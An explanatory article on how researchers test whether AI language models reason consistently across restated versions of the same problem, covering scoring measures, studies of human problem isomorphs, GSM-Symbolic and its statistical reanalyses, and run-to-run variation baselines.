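# Testing whether AI models reason consistently when the same problem is restated

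## What counts as the same problem

Consistency tests measure whether an AI language model reasons the same way when someone restates a problem. A researcher writes several versions of one problem by changing the names, numbers or sentence order, or by using a logically equivalent wording. The researcher then runs the model on each version and compares the answers and any written working. Researchers cannot tell from a single score on a set of problems whether the model has a method for problems of that kind or relies on something tied to the particular text, such as a remembered solution or a familiar phrase.

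A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It usually picks among the likely continuations partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. A model may answer a math problem at once or write out steps first. Those steps are its written reasoning, or trace. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results.

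Much of the research on restated problems starts from GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 collection of several thousand grade-school word problems that each take a few steps of arithmetic. The best-known test using restated problems is GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark that turned some of the GSM8K problems into fill-in templates.

### One problem in six versions

Take a problem in the style of GSM8K, with five restatements.

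| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mia has 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5. How many remain? | 19 |
| Renamed | Omar has 4 crates of 6 lemons and gives away 5. How many remain? | 19 |
| New numbers | Mia has 7 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 9. How many remain? | 47 |
| Reordered | Mia gives away 5 pens. She had 4 boxes of 6. How many remain? | 19 |
| Reworded | Each of Mia's 4 boxes holds 6 pens. After she hands 5 pens to friends, how many does she still have? | 19 |
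| Another subject | Four 6-volt batteries in series power a lamp and a heater, also in series. The voltage across the lamp is 5 volts. What is it across the heater? | 19 |

The six versions form a problem family. Every restatement here is an isomorphic reformulation, meaning it keeps the structure of the original (equal groups, minus a part), so it can still be solved by multiplying and then subtracting. Renaming, reordering and rewording are surface changes because they don't change the correct answer. Replacing the names and numbers with blanks gives a template, and each way of filling the blanks gives a template variant.

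Researchers often use "equivalent" for three different relations between versions of a problem. They cannot use a test built on one relation to answer a question about another.

Having the same answer does not make two statements the same problem, since "What is 20 minus 1?" also has the answer 19. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a rewrite to keep the quantities, relations and assumptions, the constraints and the goal, and the set of correct answers with their format. The rewrite also must not reveal any of the solution. A version in which Mia starts with 24 pens breaks that rule because the solver no longer has to do the multiplication. A rewrite that follows these rules is legal even if it suggests different subgoals or a different method. Applying the rules still takes judgment. Two annotators independently labeled 240 rewrites as legal or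 illegal and agreed on 95% of them, but on only 91% of those that removed surface detail.

Versions with the same answer are easy to compare, since a model that gives two different answers must have gotten at least one wrong. But they are poor at detecting recall. If the Mia problem and its solution were in the training data, a model might recognize the problem under the new names and reproduce 19 without calculating anything.

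Changing the numbers guards against recall better, because the procedure stays the same but the remembered answer is no longer correct. It also changes the arithmetic. Going from 4 × 6 − 5 = 19 to 7 × 8 − 9 = 47 adds little difficulty, but going to 387 × 46 − 219 turns the item into a test of long multiplication.

Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, show how easily restating a problem can be confused with changing its numbers. They gave five models 85 algebra word problems, each as a story, as an equation and as an equation in words, plus a version with altered numbers that they call isomorphic. In one story, George rides out by bus at 20 miles an hour and walks back at 3, and the whole trip takes six hours. In the isomorphic version, the speeds are 10 and 2 and the total is five hours. The one-way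 distance drops from 360/23 miles to 25/3, yet the paper describes such changes as "paraphrase level". A paraphrase would have kept the answer the same, and a model that does worse on the new version may do so because the new fractions are harder to work with. The equation version has a different flaw. In the story, the question of how far George went could refer to the one-way distance or the round trip, but the equation solves only for the one-way distance. A model that answers the two versions differently may therefore have read the story in a defensible way.

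The battery problem has the same structure but requires different background knowledge. Its text doesn't suggest multiplying or subtracting, so the solver has to know that the voltages of batteries in series add up and that the lamp and the heater share the total. This version can show whether a model can apply a method outside its usual setting. But a model that fails may lack either the method or the physics, and it takes a further question about the physics alone to tell which.

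People also have trouble applying what they know to a problem with the same structure in a different subject. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) found that students who had learned a topic in physics almost never applied it to algebra problems with the same structure. Transfer from algebra to physics was better, but it declined when the physics problems were embedded in a discussion of motion. A model that solves the pen problem but misses the battery problem has a similar weakness.

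### What a stable procedure predicts

Suppose a solver handles the Mia problem in two stages. It reads the text and identifies three quantities and their roles: the number of groups *g*, the size of each group *s*, and the amount removed *r*. Then it computes *g* × *s* − *r*. Mia's name plays no part in the calculation, and neither does the order of the sentences, provided the solver has assigned the roles correctly. New numbers change only the values put into the formula. A solver that does this on every version has a stable procedure and should get all six versions right.

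That prediction holds only if the solver reads each version correctly, knows the background facts it needs, and makes no arithmetic mistakes. A wrong answer on the reordered version therefore shows that either the reasoning or one of these conditions failed, but not which. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) makes this point with a distinction from the psychology of human reasoning, between reasoning *to* an interpretation, which means working out what the problem is, and reasoning *from* an interpretation, which means deriving the conclusion. A model that gets a restatement wrong may have understood the problem and made a mistake in the derivation, or misread the problem and reasoned correctly from there, and its pair of answers would look the same in both cases.

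Chance errors can also look like sensitivity to wording. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, whatever the wording, and its errors are independent, it will get all six versions right in only about 74% of families (0.95⁶). Roughly a quarter of families would then contain at least one error, even though the wording had no effect.

The form in which a model must answer also affects its results. In one condition, Nath and colleagues allowed only a final answer, with no working, and counted badly formatted replies as wrong. In another, the model had to write Python code, which a computer then ran. Some models that had done poorly with direct answers did well with code, so at least part of their earlier failure was not due to misunderstanding the problem. But code also introduced new failures, such as programs that crashed or broke the output rules, and it did not make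 every model more consistent across versions.

Success is no easier to interpret. A solver that multiplies the first two numbers in the text and subtracts the third gets five of the six versions right, including the one about batteries, without understanding anything about pens or voltage. It fails only on the reordered version, where it calculates 5 × 4 − 6 and gets 14. A slightly better solver, which subtracts whichever number is next to "gives away", gets the reordered version right too.

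Some real tests can be solved by a shortcut. Jiang and Zhai gave models lists of comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", that together place between 4 and 1,024 people in a line. The question was always about the two people at the ends, and each of them appears in only one comparison. If Amy is one of them and her comparison puts her in front of her neighbor, she is first in the whole line, so the solver can answer without following the chain. Renaming the people and shuffling the sentences leaves this shortcut intact. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge it and treat success as evidence only about the versions and sizes they tested.

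A model that uses a stable procedure will give consistent answers if the conditions for that inference hold. But inferring a stable procedure from consistent answers is a guess, and its strength depends on which shortcuts the restated versions rule out. Restating the problem in several different ways helps because different changes make different shortcuts fail.

The same asymmetry appears in metamorphic testing, which Jiang and Zhai cite as a precedent. Software engineers have used this method since at least 1998 to check programs when nobody knows the correct output in advance. For example, a tester may have no independent way to find the shortest route across a large network of two-way streets, but the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If a program returns two different lengths, it has a fault. A program that wrongly returns zero for every trip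 would still pass this check. The expected relation can also be something other than equality. If Mia gives away one more pen, the correct answer goes down by one. Restated word problems usually come with known answers, so researchers can also catch a model that is consistently wrong.

### Isomorphic puzzles and human solvers

These tests also grew out of a line of psychology experiments that John Hayes and Herbert Simon began publishing in 1974. They started from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three disks of different sizes on three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time, takes only the top disk from a peg, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Hayes and Simon then wrote stories with the same structure, about three monsters of different sizes holding globes of different sizes.

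*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of two such puzzles. In Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to one another. Only one globe may move at a time, a monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and no globe may go to a monster that already has a larger one. In Monster Change, the monsters keep their globes and change the sizes. Only one globe may change at a time, the larger monster has priority when two globes are the same size, and no globe may take on the size of a larger monster's globe. Each position and each legal move in one puzzle corresponds to one in the other, so a computer searching through the possible moves would face the same task in both.

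People do not. In the studies by Hayes and Simon, which include a much-cited paper from 1976, Monster Change took about twice as long as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of isomorphs in 1985 and found ratios of up to 16 to 1 between the hardest and the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. Merely swapping the characters did much less. When psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals of a well-known river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, solution times did not measurably change. People are not invariant, then, but the kind of restatement matters a good deal. (They are sensitive to the order of premises as well.)

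Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, distinguishes two ways in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if each can be built from the other without loss, and computationally equivalent if a solver can draw the same conclusions from each with about the same amount of work. His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line cutting it into two squares and another running from corner to corner. To show that the lines cross inside the rectangle, a solver could write a proof from axioms, solve a pair of equations, or look at a drawing. All three forms contain the same information, but the drawing takes most people far less work. Computational equivalence depends on the solver, so two wordings could be equivalent for a person but not for a language model, or the reverse.

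Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the extra difficulty of Monster Change to working memory, the small store of items that a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in that puzzle, the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another globe, whereas in Monster Move the sizes don't change. The recordings of people's moves also show two phases. For most of the session, people moved slowly and ended up no closer to the goal than when they began. Once they had mastered the rules, they moved quickly to the solution in the last minute or so, at a similar speed in every version. The large differences between versions arose in the first phase. By the end, people were carrying out much the same plan in each puzzle, so a big gap between two versions is compatible with a shared procedure that one wording makes harder to reach.

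In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) argue that Monster Change is hard less because it strains memory than because students lack a usable mental picture of it, since everyday objects move from place to place but do not swap sizes. They put the puzzles on a computer screen, where students could click on the objects and watch them change. This halved the time on Monster Change compared with pencil and paper but brought no gain on the Tower of Hanoi. The experiment was small, with 26 students, only six of them on paper.

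It also shows that the ratios are only rough. Those six students averaged 42 minutes on Monster Change, compared with 14 minutes for a comparable group in the 1985 study and 29 minutes in the work Hayes and Simon published in 1977, where the three-disk Tower of Hanoi took less than two minutes. These figures are all solution times, whereas tests of language models mostly count wrong answers, so a ratio of 16 to 1 among students has no direct counterpart in a model's accuracy.

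## How consistency is scored, and what plain accuracy hides

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. When questions are grouped into families, each made up of an original and its restatements, accuracy still counts every version separately, regardless of family. Family consistency is the share of families in which the model gets every version right. Invariance is the share of pairs, each an original and one restatement, in which the model gets both right or both wrong.

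Suppose model A solves Mia's pen problem only in its original form and a second problem only in its restated form, while model B solves both forms of the pen problem and neither form of the second. Each model scores 50% on the originals and 50% on the restatements. But A's invariance is 0% and B's is 100%, and only B has solved a whole family.

### Right twice, wrong twice or split

Jiang and Zhai sort matched pairs by their outcome. *R* is the share of pairs with both answers right, *D* the share with both wrong, and *U* the share with exactly one right. Every pair has one of these outcomes, and a split pair contributes half as many right answers as a pair in *R*, so:

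- *R* + *D* + *U* = 1
- mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2
- invariance = *R* + *D*

With only two versions per family, *R* is also the family consistency.

They applied this to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. It answered yes/no questions about the order of people in a line, and got 70.0% of the originals and 72.0% of the restatements right. With those scores, it could have answered both versions correctly in as few as 42% of the pairs (70 + 72 − 100) or as many as 70%. The share of pairs with only one correct answer would be 58% in the first case and 2% in the second.

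The actual values were *R* = 54.6%, *D* = 12.6% and *U* = 32.9% (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding). Mean accuracy is then 54.6 + 32.9/2, or about 71%. But the model was right about one version and wrong about the other on a third of the pairs. Of the 1,800 pairs, 278 went from right to wrong under restatement and 314 from wrong to right, so the changes nearly canceled out. Jiang and Zhai used McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, and found no significant difference in accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the accuracies would have concluded that restating the problems made no difference.

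Invariance also hides whether matching results are right or wrong. GPT-5-mini would still score 67.1% if it had answered both versions incorrectly in every pair with matching results. When answers are numbers, two wrong answers can differ and still count toward invariance. For example, if a model answers 14 to one version of Mia's problem and 29 to another, and both are wrong, the pair counts toward *D* and therefore toward invariance.

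### Agreement from habit

A model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly invariant. If "yes" is correct half the time, its accuracy, *R* and *D* are all 50%. Jiang and Zhai saw nearly the same result in an earlier round of tests. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the same answer to both versions in 91% to 98% of pairs when the lists held 8 to 32 people. Its accuracy was about 50% because it answered "yes" to nearly every question.

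They correct for such habits by asking how often two answers would agree if the model ignored the question. If it says "yes" with frequency *q*, two unrelated answers agree with probability *e* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The corrected score is the part of the possible agreement above *e* that the model achieves:

κ = (invariance − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

If a model says "yes" 90% of the time, its expected agreement *e* is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, so an observed invariance of 82% gives a κ of 0. If a model says "yes" half the time, *e* is 50%, and the same invariance gives a κ of 0.64. On lists of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (again with minimal reasoning) had almost identical invariance, 67.3% and 67.0%, but κ was 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.16 for GPT-5, whose answers leaned more heavily toward one answer.

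κ has limits of its own. For a model that always says "yes" it comes out as zero divided by zero and is undefined. It also corrects only for habit and takes no account of error: a model that reliably gives the wrong answer, with a balanced mix of "yes" and "no", gets a perfect 1. So κ needs to be read next to *R*. It matters less for problems like Mia's, where the answer could be any number and two unrelated guesses would rarely coincide.

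### How small error rates compound

As with the six versions of Mia's problem, chance errors alone make family consistency lower than accuracy. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its family consistency on families of four is 88.5% (0.97⁴).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. More than half of the questions are about an image. They form 136 families, each with one original and three variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on whole families.

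The family score is the chance that a model answers all four questions correctly four times each, which makes 16 right answers in a row. The gap between 85.8% and 88.5% therefore can't be attributed to the variants alone. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers per question and calculated how often four answers drawn from those six would all be right. A model with five right answers out of six gets only a third of the credit for that question, because only 5 of the 15 possible draws leave out the wrong answer. Family consistency as defined above, with one answer per version, is more lenient and can't be lower than their score.

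If all 16 answers were independent and each had a 97% chance of being right, the family score would be about 61%. The real scores are much higher because a model that gets a question right once usually gets it right again. The table separates the two kinds of repetition. Its "predicted" column takes the score for answering one question correctly all four times and raises it to the fourth power, which assumes that failures on the four questions in a family are unrelated.

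| Model | One answer right | Four answers to one question all right | Family score, predicted | Family score, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

The predictions come within about three points of the observed scores. Among the top 12 models, the observed scores were 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than predicted, so a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family. Compounding also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families.

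Much of the shortfall has nothing to do with the variants. Averaged over the 18 models, about half came from questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others. The rest came from questions that a model missed all six times, and different models often missed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined. That variant is probably just harder than the rest of its family.

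Many of the variants change the task instead of restating it. In one family, the original asks for the color of the second letter in each word of a picture, and a variant with a different picture asks for the colors of all the vowels. Both questions take the same skill, but their correct answers differ. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. People got 90.8% of the originals right but did not attempt the variants, so there is no human family score to compare with 85.8%.

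The exam shows that even the best models of late 2026 are not fully dependable on simple questions. It provides much less evidence of whether they abandon a working method when someone rewords a problem.

### What compounding leaves unexplained

In *FormInv*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tried to measure how much of the difference between models is due to compounding. They took 50 theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and had GPT-4o reword each one in up to eight ways, such as swapping the sides of an inequality or replacing a term like "prime" with its definition. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged each statement true or false.

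Family consistency ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. Haiku's accuracy was only about 10 points lower than DeepSeek V3's (86.0% against 96.4%), but compounding over roughly seven statements per theorem turns 86.0% into about 33% and 96.4% into about 77%.

For a more careful estimate, Thomas and Thomas randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among all the statements 10,000 times. This kept the model's totals the same but broke any link between its errors and particular theorems. The best and worst models were 40.3 points apart in the shuffled data, compared with 32.0 points in the real data, so compounding alone would have produced a bigger gap than the one they observed.

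What it could not produce was the way errors bunched together. Real family consistency was about 9 points higher than in the shuffled data on average, and the difference was significant for six of the eight models they checked. It may seem odd that bunched errors raise consistency, but errors that pile up on a few theorems leave more of the other theorems untouched. If a model either knew a theorem in every wording or missed it in every wording, its family consistency would equal its accuracy. For Haiku that would be 86%, and with errors scattered at random it would be about 33%. The actual 50% lies between the two. Some of Haiku's errors therefore go with the theorem as a whole, and many go with a particular wording. (Statisticians often handle such data with mixed-effects models, which give each problem its own level of difficulty.)

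Thomas and Thomas propose the conditional inconsistency rate to focus on wording. It counts only the theorems that a model judges correctly in their original form, and gives the share of these that the model misjudges in at least one rewording. Thomas and Thomas also compared the models on the 43 theorems that all of them judged correctly in the original form. DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one rewording of two of these theorems (4.7%), and Haiku did so for 18 (41.9%). In a larger set with 84 such theorems, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%, respectively.

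This measure is only partly immune to the compounding objection, although Thomas and Thomas maintain that it is immune. Every model now starts from theorems it got right, but one error among about six rewordings still counts as a failure. If errors are independent, a model that is right on 99% of the rewordings would have a failure rate of about 6%, and one that is right on 91% would have a rate of about 43%. An eight-point difference in accuracy per rewording is therefore enough to produce a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek V3 and Haiku. More accurate models also tended to have lower failure rates (a rank correlation of −0.57), so the measure isn't independent of general ability.

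These results could also be misleading, because every original theorem is true and a model that always answered "true" would look flawless. To check for this, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false counterpart to each theorem and tested two models on rewordings of both. Sonnet got every version right for 86% of the false statements and 74% of the true ones, while Haiku did so for 82% and 50%. Neither model was simply answering "true", and rewording mostly made them reject true statements.

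Some apparent failures were caused by errors in the rewordings. For example, if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that the number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each". That is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1, so a model that rejects it is correct. The authors inspected 15 rewordings of this type and found similar errors in seven. They now flag a rewording as suspect when at least six of the nine models get it wrong after judging the original correctly.

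A similar rule, applied to an existing benchmark called MathCheck, flagged four of 129 problem groups. Dropping those four moved GPT-4o from second place to last among four closely matched models. The rule misses faulty rewordings that don't change the models' answers, and a manual check found four of those. It could also discard a sound rewording that most of the models get wrong, which is the kind of failure a consistency test is meant to detect.

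### Running the same prompt again

A changed answer means little unless we know how often the model changes its answer anyway. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they switched the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, though the first figure alone would look like evidence of gender bias.

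Paraphrasing is a sensible baseline for a study of gender, but in a study of restated problems it is the change being tested. Such a study needs a milder baseline. The resampling baseline is how often the answer or the written reasoning changes when the identical prompt is run again.

Scores can vary substantially between identical runs. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times without changing anything. A strategy is a way of using the model, such as asking for one direct answer or having it search through many partial solutions. On questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy outscored the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Someone who tried each strategy once would have had almost a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one score higher.

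In the cases that Potamitis and colleagues checked, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Potamitis and colleagues suspect causes such as the way providers batch requests, but they did not test this. Thomas and Thomas, by contrast, found almost no variation at temperature zero when they repeated the original statements, most of which called for a one-word answer. The baseline evidently depends on the set-up, so researchers have to measure it each time.

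ReasonBENCH tracks the scores of whole benchmarks and leaves variation on individual problems to future work. A consistency test has to measure that variation, because a model's total score can stay the same while its answers to particular problems change. Jiang and Zhai measured it by sending each original prompt a second time. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to 75.1% of the questions when the prompt was repeated, compared with 67.1% across versions, so about 25% of its answers differed even when nothing had changed. GPT-4.1 had a similar gap, with 96.4% agreement on identical prompts and 87.9% across versions, but its rate of disagreement more than tripled, from 3.6% to 12.1%. All six of their main models agreed less across versions than on repeats, by 5.9 to 11.1 points. The gap nearly vanished for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning effort, which had 98.8% agreement on repeats and 98.4% across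 versions.

Rerunning only the original leaves a problem, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The restated prompt may produce more random answers than the original did. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability *p*₁ in the original wording and *p*₂ in the restatement. Then the chances of agreement are:

- two runs of the original: *p*₁² + (1 − *p*₁)²
- two runs of the restatement: *p*₂² + (1 − *p*₂)²
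- one run of each: *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

With *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₂ = 0.80, these come to 90.5%, 68% and 77%. Restating the question seems to lower agreement by 13.5 points if the baseline is the original's repeat rate, but by only 2.25 points if it is the average of the two repeat rates (79.25%). The drop from the average always equals (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², here 0.15². A real loss of 15 points in accuracy can therefore look like a large drop in agreement or a tiny one, depending on the baseline. Running both versions many times and comparing *p*₁ with *p*₂ directly is safer.

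Thomas and Thomas sampled eight answers to every statement at a temperature of 0.7 and called a slip systematic if the model got the rewording right in no more than a quarter of the samples. Among the theorems that Haiku judged correctly in the original form, 37.5% had some slip and 35.4% had a systematic one. For Sonnet, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%. Random variation explains only about two percentage points of either model's rate, so Haiku's sensitivity to these rewordings is real. With 50 theorems, the differences among most of the other models were too small to rank them.

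## Changing names and numbers in school word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and found that most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions. The Apple researchers took this as a sign that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't truly reason. Later researchers have confirmed a drop for some models but have also found more ordinary reasons for it, including chance, harder arithmetic and faulty questions.

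### From a problem to a template

On Mia's pen problem, the Apple method would work like this:

1. An annotator replaces the parts that can vary with slots: "{name} has {g} boxes of {s} {item} and gives away {r}. How many remain?"
2. The annotator gives each slot its permitted values, such as a list of common first names for {name} and the whole numbers from 2 to 12 for {g}.
3. The annotator adds conditions that keep the problem sensible. Mia can't give away more pens than she has, so *r* can't exceed *g* × *s*. If she shared the pens equally among friends, the number of pens would also have to be divisible by the number of friends, or the answer would include a fraction of a pen.
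4. The annotator writes the answer as a formula, here *g* × *s* − *r*.
5. A program draws values for the slots, rejects any draw that breaks a condition, and computes the answer.

Software then checks that the template contains none of the original values, and that those values meet the conditions and give the original answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues also read ten random versions of each template. After testing the models, they looked again at any question that fewer than two models had solved.

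Some faulty questions still got through. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which Andre caught 6 cod. The task is to work out how much he will earn by selling them all, but the text gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish. In another version Faisal caught 4 cod, and the text again gives only three weights. The template apparently varies the number of fish without changing the number of weights.

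### The drop and the spread

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets with one version of every template. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and four were from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview. Each prompt gave eight solved problems before the question. All the models except the two from the o1 series always chose the most likely next word.

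Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 88% of the 100 original questions and an average of 82.1% of the new versions, with about 15 points between its best and worst sets. Google's Gemma 2 9B solved 87% and 79.1%, with a gap of more than 12 points. The strongest models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions than on the originals.

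The team also changed names and numbers separately. With new names only, the models' scores varied from set to set, but the original score was usually close to the middle of the range. With new numbers only, the average fell and the spread grew, and changing both made the results slightly worse still. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a grade-school student who understood the math would not vary this much when only the names change. They hypothesize that the models match each question to similar ones from training and reproduce the steps that went with them.

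### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Part of the case for that hypothesis comes from a different test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark to each problem that should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This test produced the largest drops in accuracy in the paper. GPT-4o fell to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18%.

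Adding an extra quantity changes the problem rather than restating it, because the solver has to decide whether the person asking meant the quantity to affect the answer. A wrong answer may therefore reflect a different reading of the question.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested how adding irrelevant sentences to word problems affects models' scores. Apple had not released its own questions of this kind, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 answered them, and their scores dropped by amounts similar to those in the Apple paper. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added sentence was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected sentence included "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which leaves the solver with two possible prices. On the 117 questions that passed, each model lost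 at most two points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

The result depends on the auditor, since a second model in that role would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. With 117 questions, a real loss of two or three points would be hard to detect, but a loss of 30 points, like GPT-4o's in the original test, would have been obvious.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer, for example by adding a third price band and a discount to a question about the cost of a phone call. Scores fell sharply on these too, but the added steps make the problems harder, so this test can't show whether a model treats equivalent problems alike.

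### How much could be chance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any question of this type. Its score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a score anywhere from 84% to 96% would be unsurprising. Many of the reported drops are within that range of variation.

Gemma 2 27B, for instance, scored 92% on the originals and averaged 88.3% on the 50 new versions. Its scores on the new versions had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so its score on the originals was 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The originals are also just one set of 100 questions, and the model would normally score that high on three or four of the 50 new sets.

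The Apple team's significance test made such gaps look far more certain because it treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the average of the 50 sets. That average has a standard error of only 0.36 points (2.56/√50), which puts Gemma's original score of 92% about ten standard errors away. But the 92% comes from one answer to each of 100 questions, so it has a standard error of nearly 3 points itself.

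The spread between sets is also about what one would expect. If Gemma 2 9B had a 79% chance of getting each question right, its set scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual figure was 3.0. In 50 random draws, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or about 13 points when the standard deviation is 3.0. The reported gap of more than 12 points therefore needs no explanation beyond Gemma solving some versions of a template and missing others.

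Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple base their reply to critics on that fact. In 2025 Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that the Apple team's analysis should have allowed for the uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions and say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. In their view, a true reasoner should always solve a renamed problem if it solved the original and never if it failed the original, rather than succeeding with some probability. They show that Gemma 2 9B doesn't behave this way.

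This argument is about consistency, which is a separate question from whether average accuracy falls. Its standard is too strict, because a solver that uses a sound method but occasionally slips would fail it. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people slip too, but expect this to be very rare on grade-school problems.

### Testing the drop template by template

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 21 open models again and analyzed the results with a mixed-effects model. The 50 versions of a template are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, so the analysis gives each template its own starting level of difficulty, called a random intercept. It then estimates how much a new version changes the chance of success compared with the original of the same template:

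log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u* + *b* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the overall level, and *u* is the adjustment for the template. *V* is 0 for the original question and 1 for a new version, so *b* measures the effect of switching to a new version. The analysis assumes that the values of *u* follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. For Gemma 2 9B, new versions multiplied the odds of success by 0.43. If the model had a 90% chance of solving a template's original question, it would have about a 79% chance of solving a new version.

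To see how certain each estimate was, Długosz and colleagues refitted the equation 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. The effect of new versions was significant at the 5% level for eight of the 20 models.

With 20 tests at that level, one false alarm is expected even if new versions make no difference to any model. Długosz and colleagues therefore also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when many are run. Only Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that lost 20 points, still showed a statistically significant difference.

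The table compares scores from the two studies, with the originals first and the new versions second. The *p*-values come from the rerun and are uncorrected.

| Model | Apple study | Rerun | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% → 41.4% | 60.0% → 39.7% | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% → 82.1% | 87.0% → 79.4% | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% → 79.1% | 69.0% → 61.1% | 0.024 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% → 74.6% | 55.0% → 47.4% | 0.026 |
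| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% → 88.3% | 90.0% → 87.6% | 0.378 |
| Gemma 7B | 50.0% → 25.6% | 48.0% → 47.7% | 0.954 |

Gemma 7B had the largest drop in the Apple study and almost none in the rerun. In the Apple results, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned variant (a copy trained further to follow requests) both score 25.6% on the new versions of the problems, with a standard deviation of 3.25. Several other pairs of related models also share identical figures, so some rows are probably duplicates. Długosz and colleagues suggest other causes for the differences between the studies, such as updated model files and small details of the prompts.

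Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These are not 19 independent confirmations, because the models all answered the same questions, but the originals evidently gave most models some advantage. A test with only 100 original answers can easily miss a drop of five points, so it would be wrong to conclude that 19 of the 20 models were unaffected.

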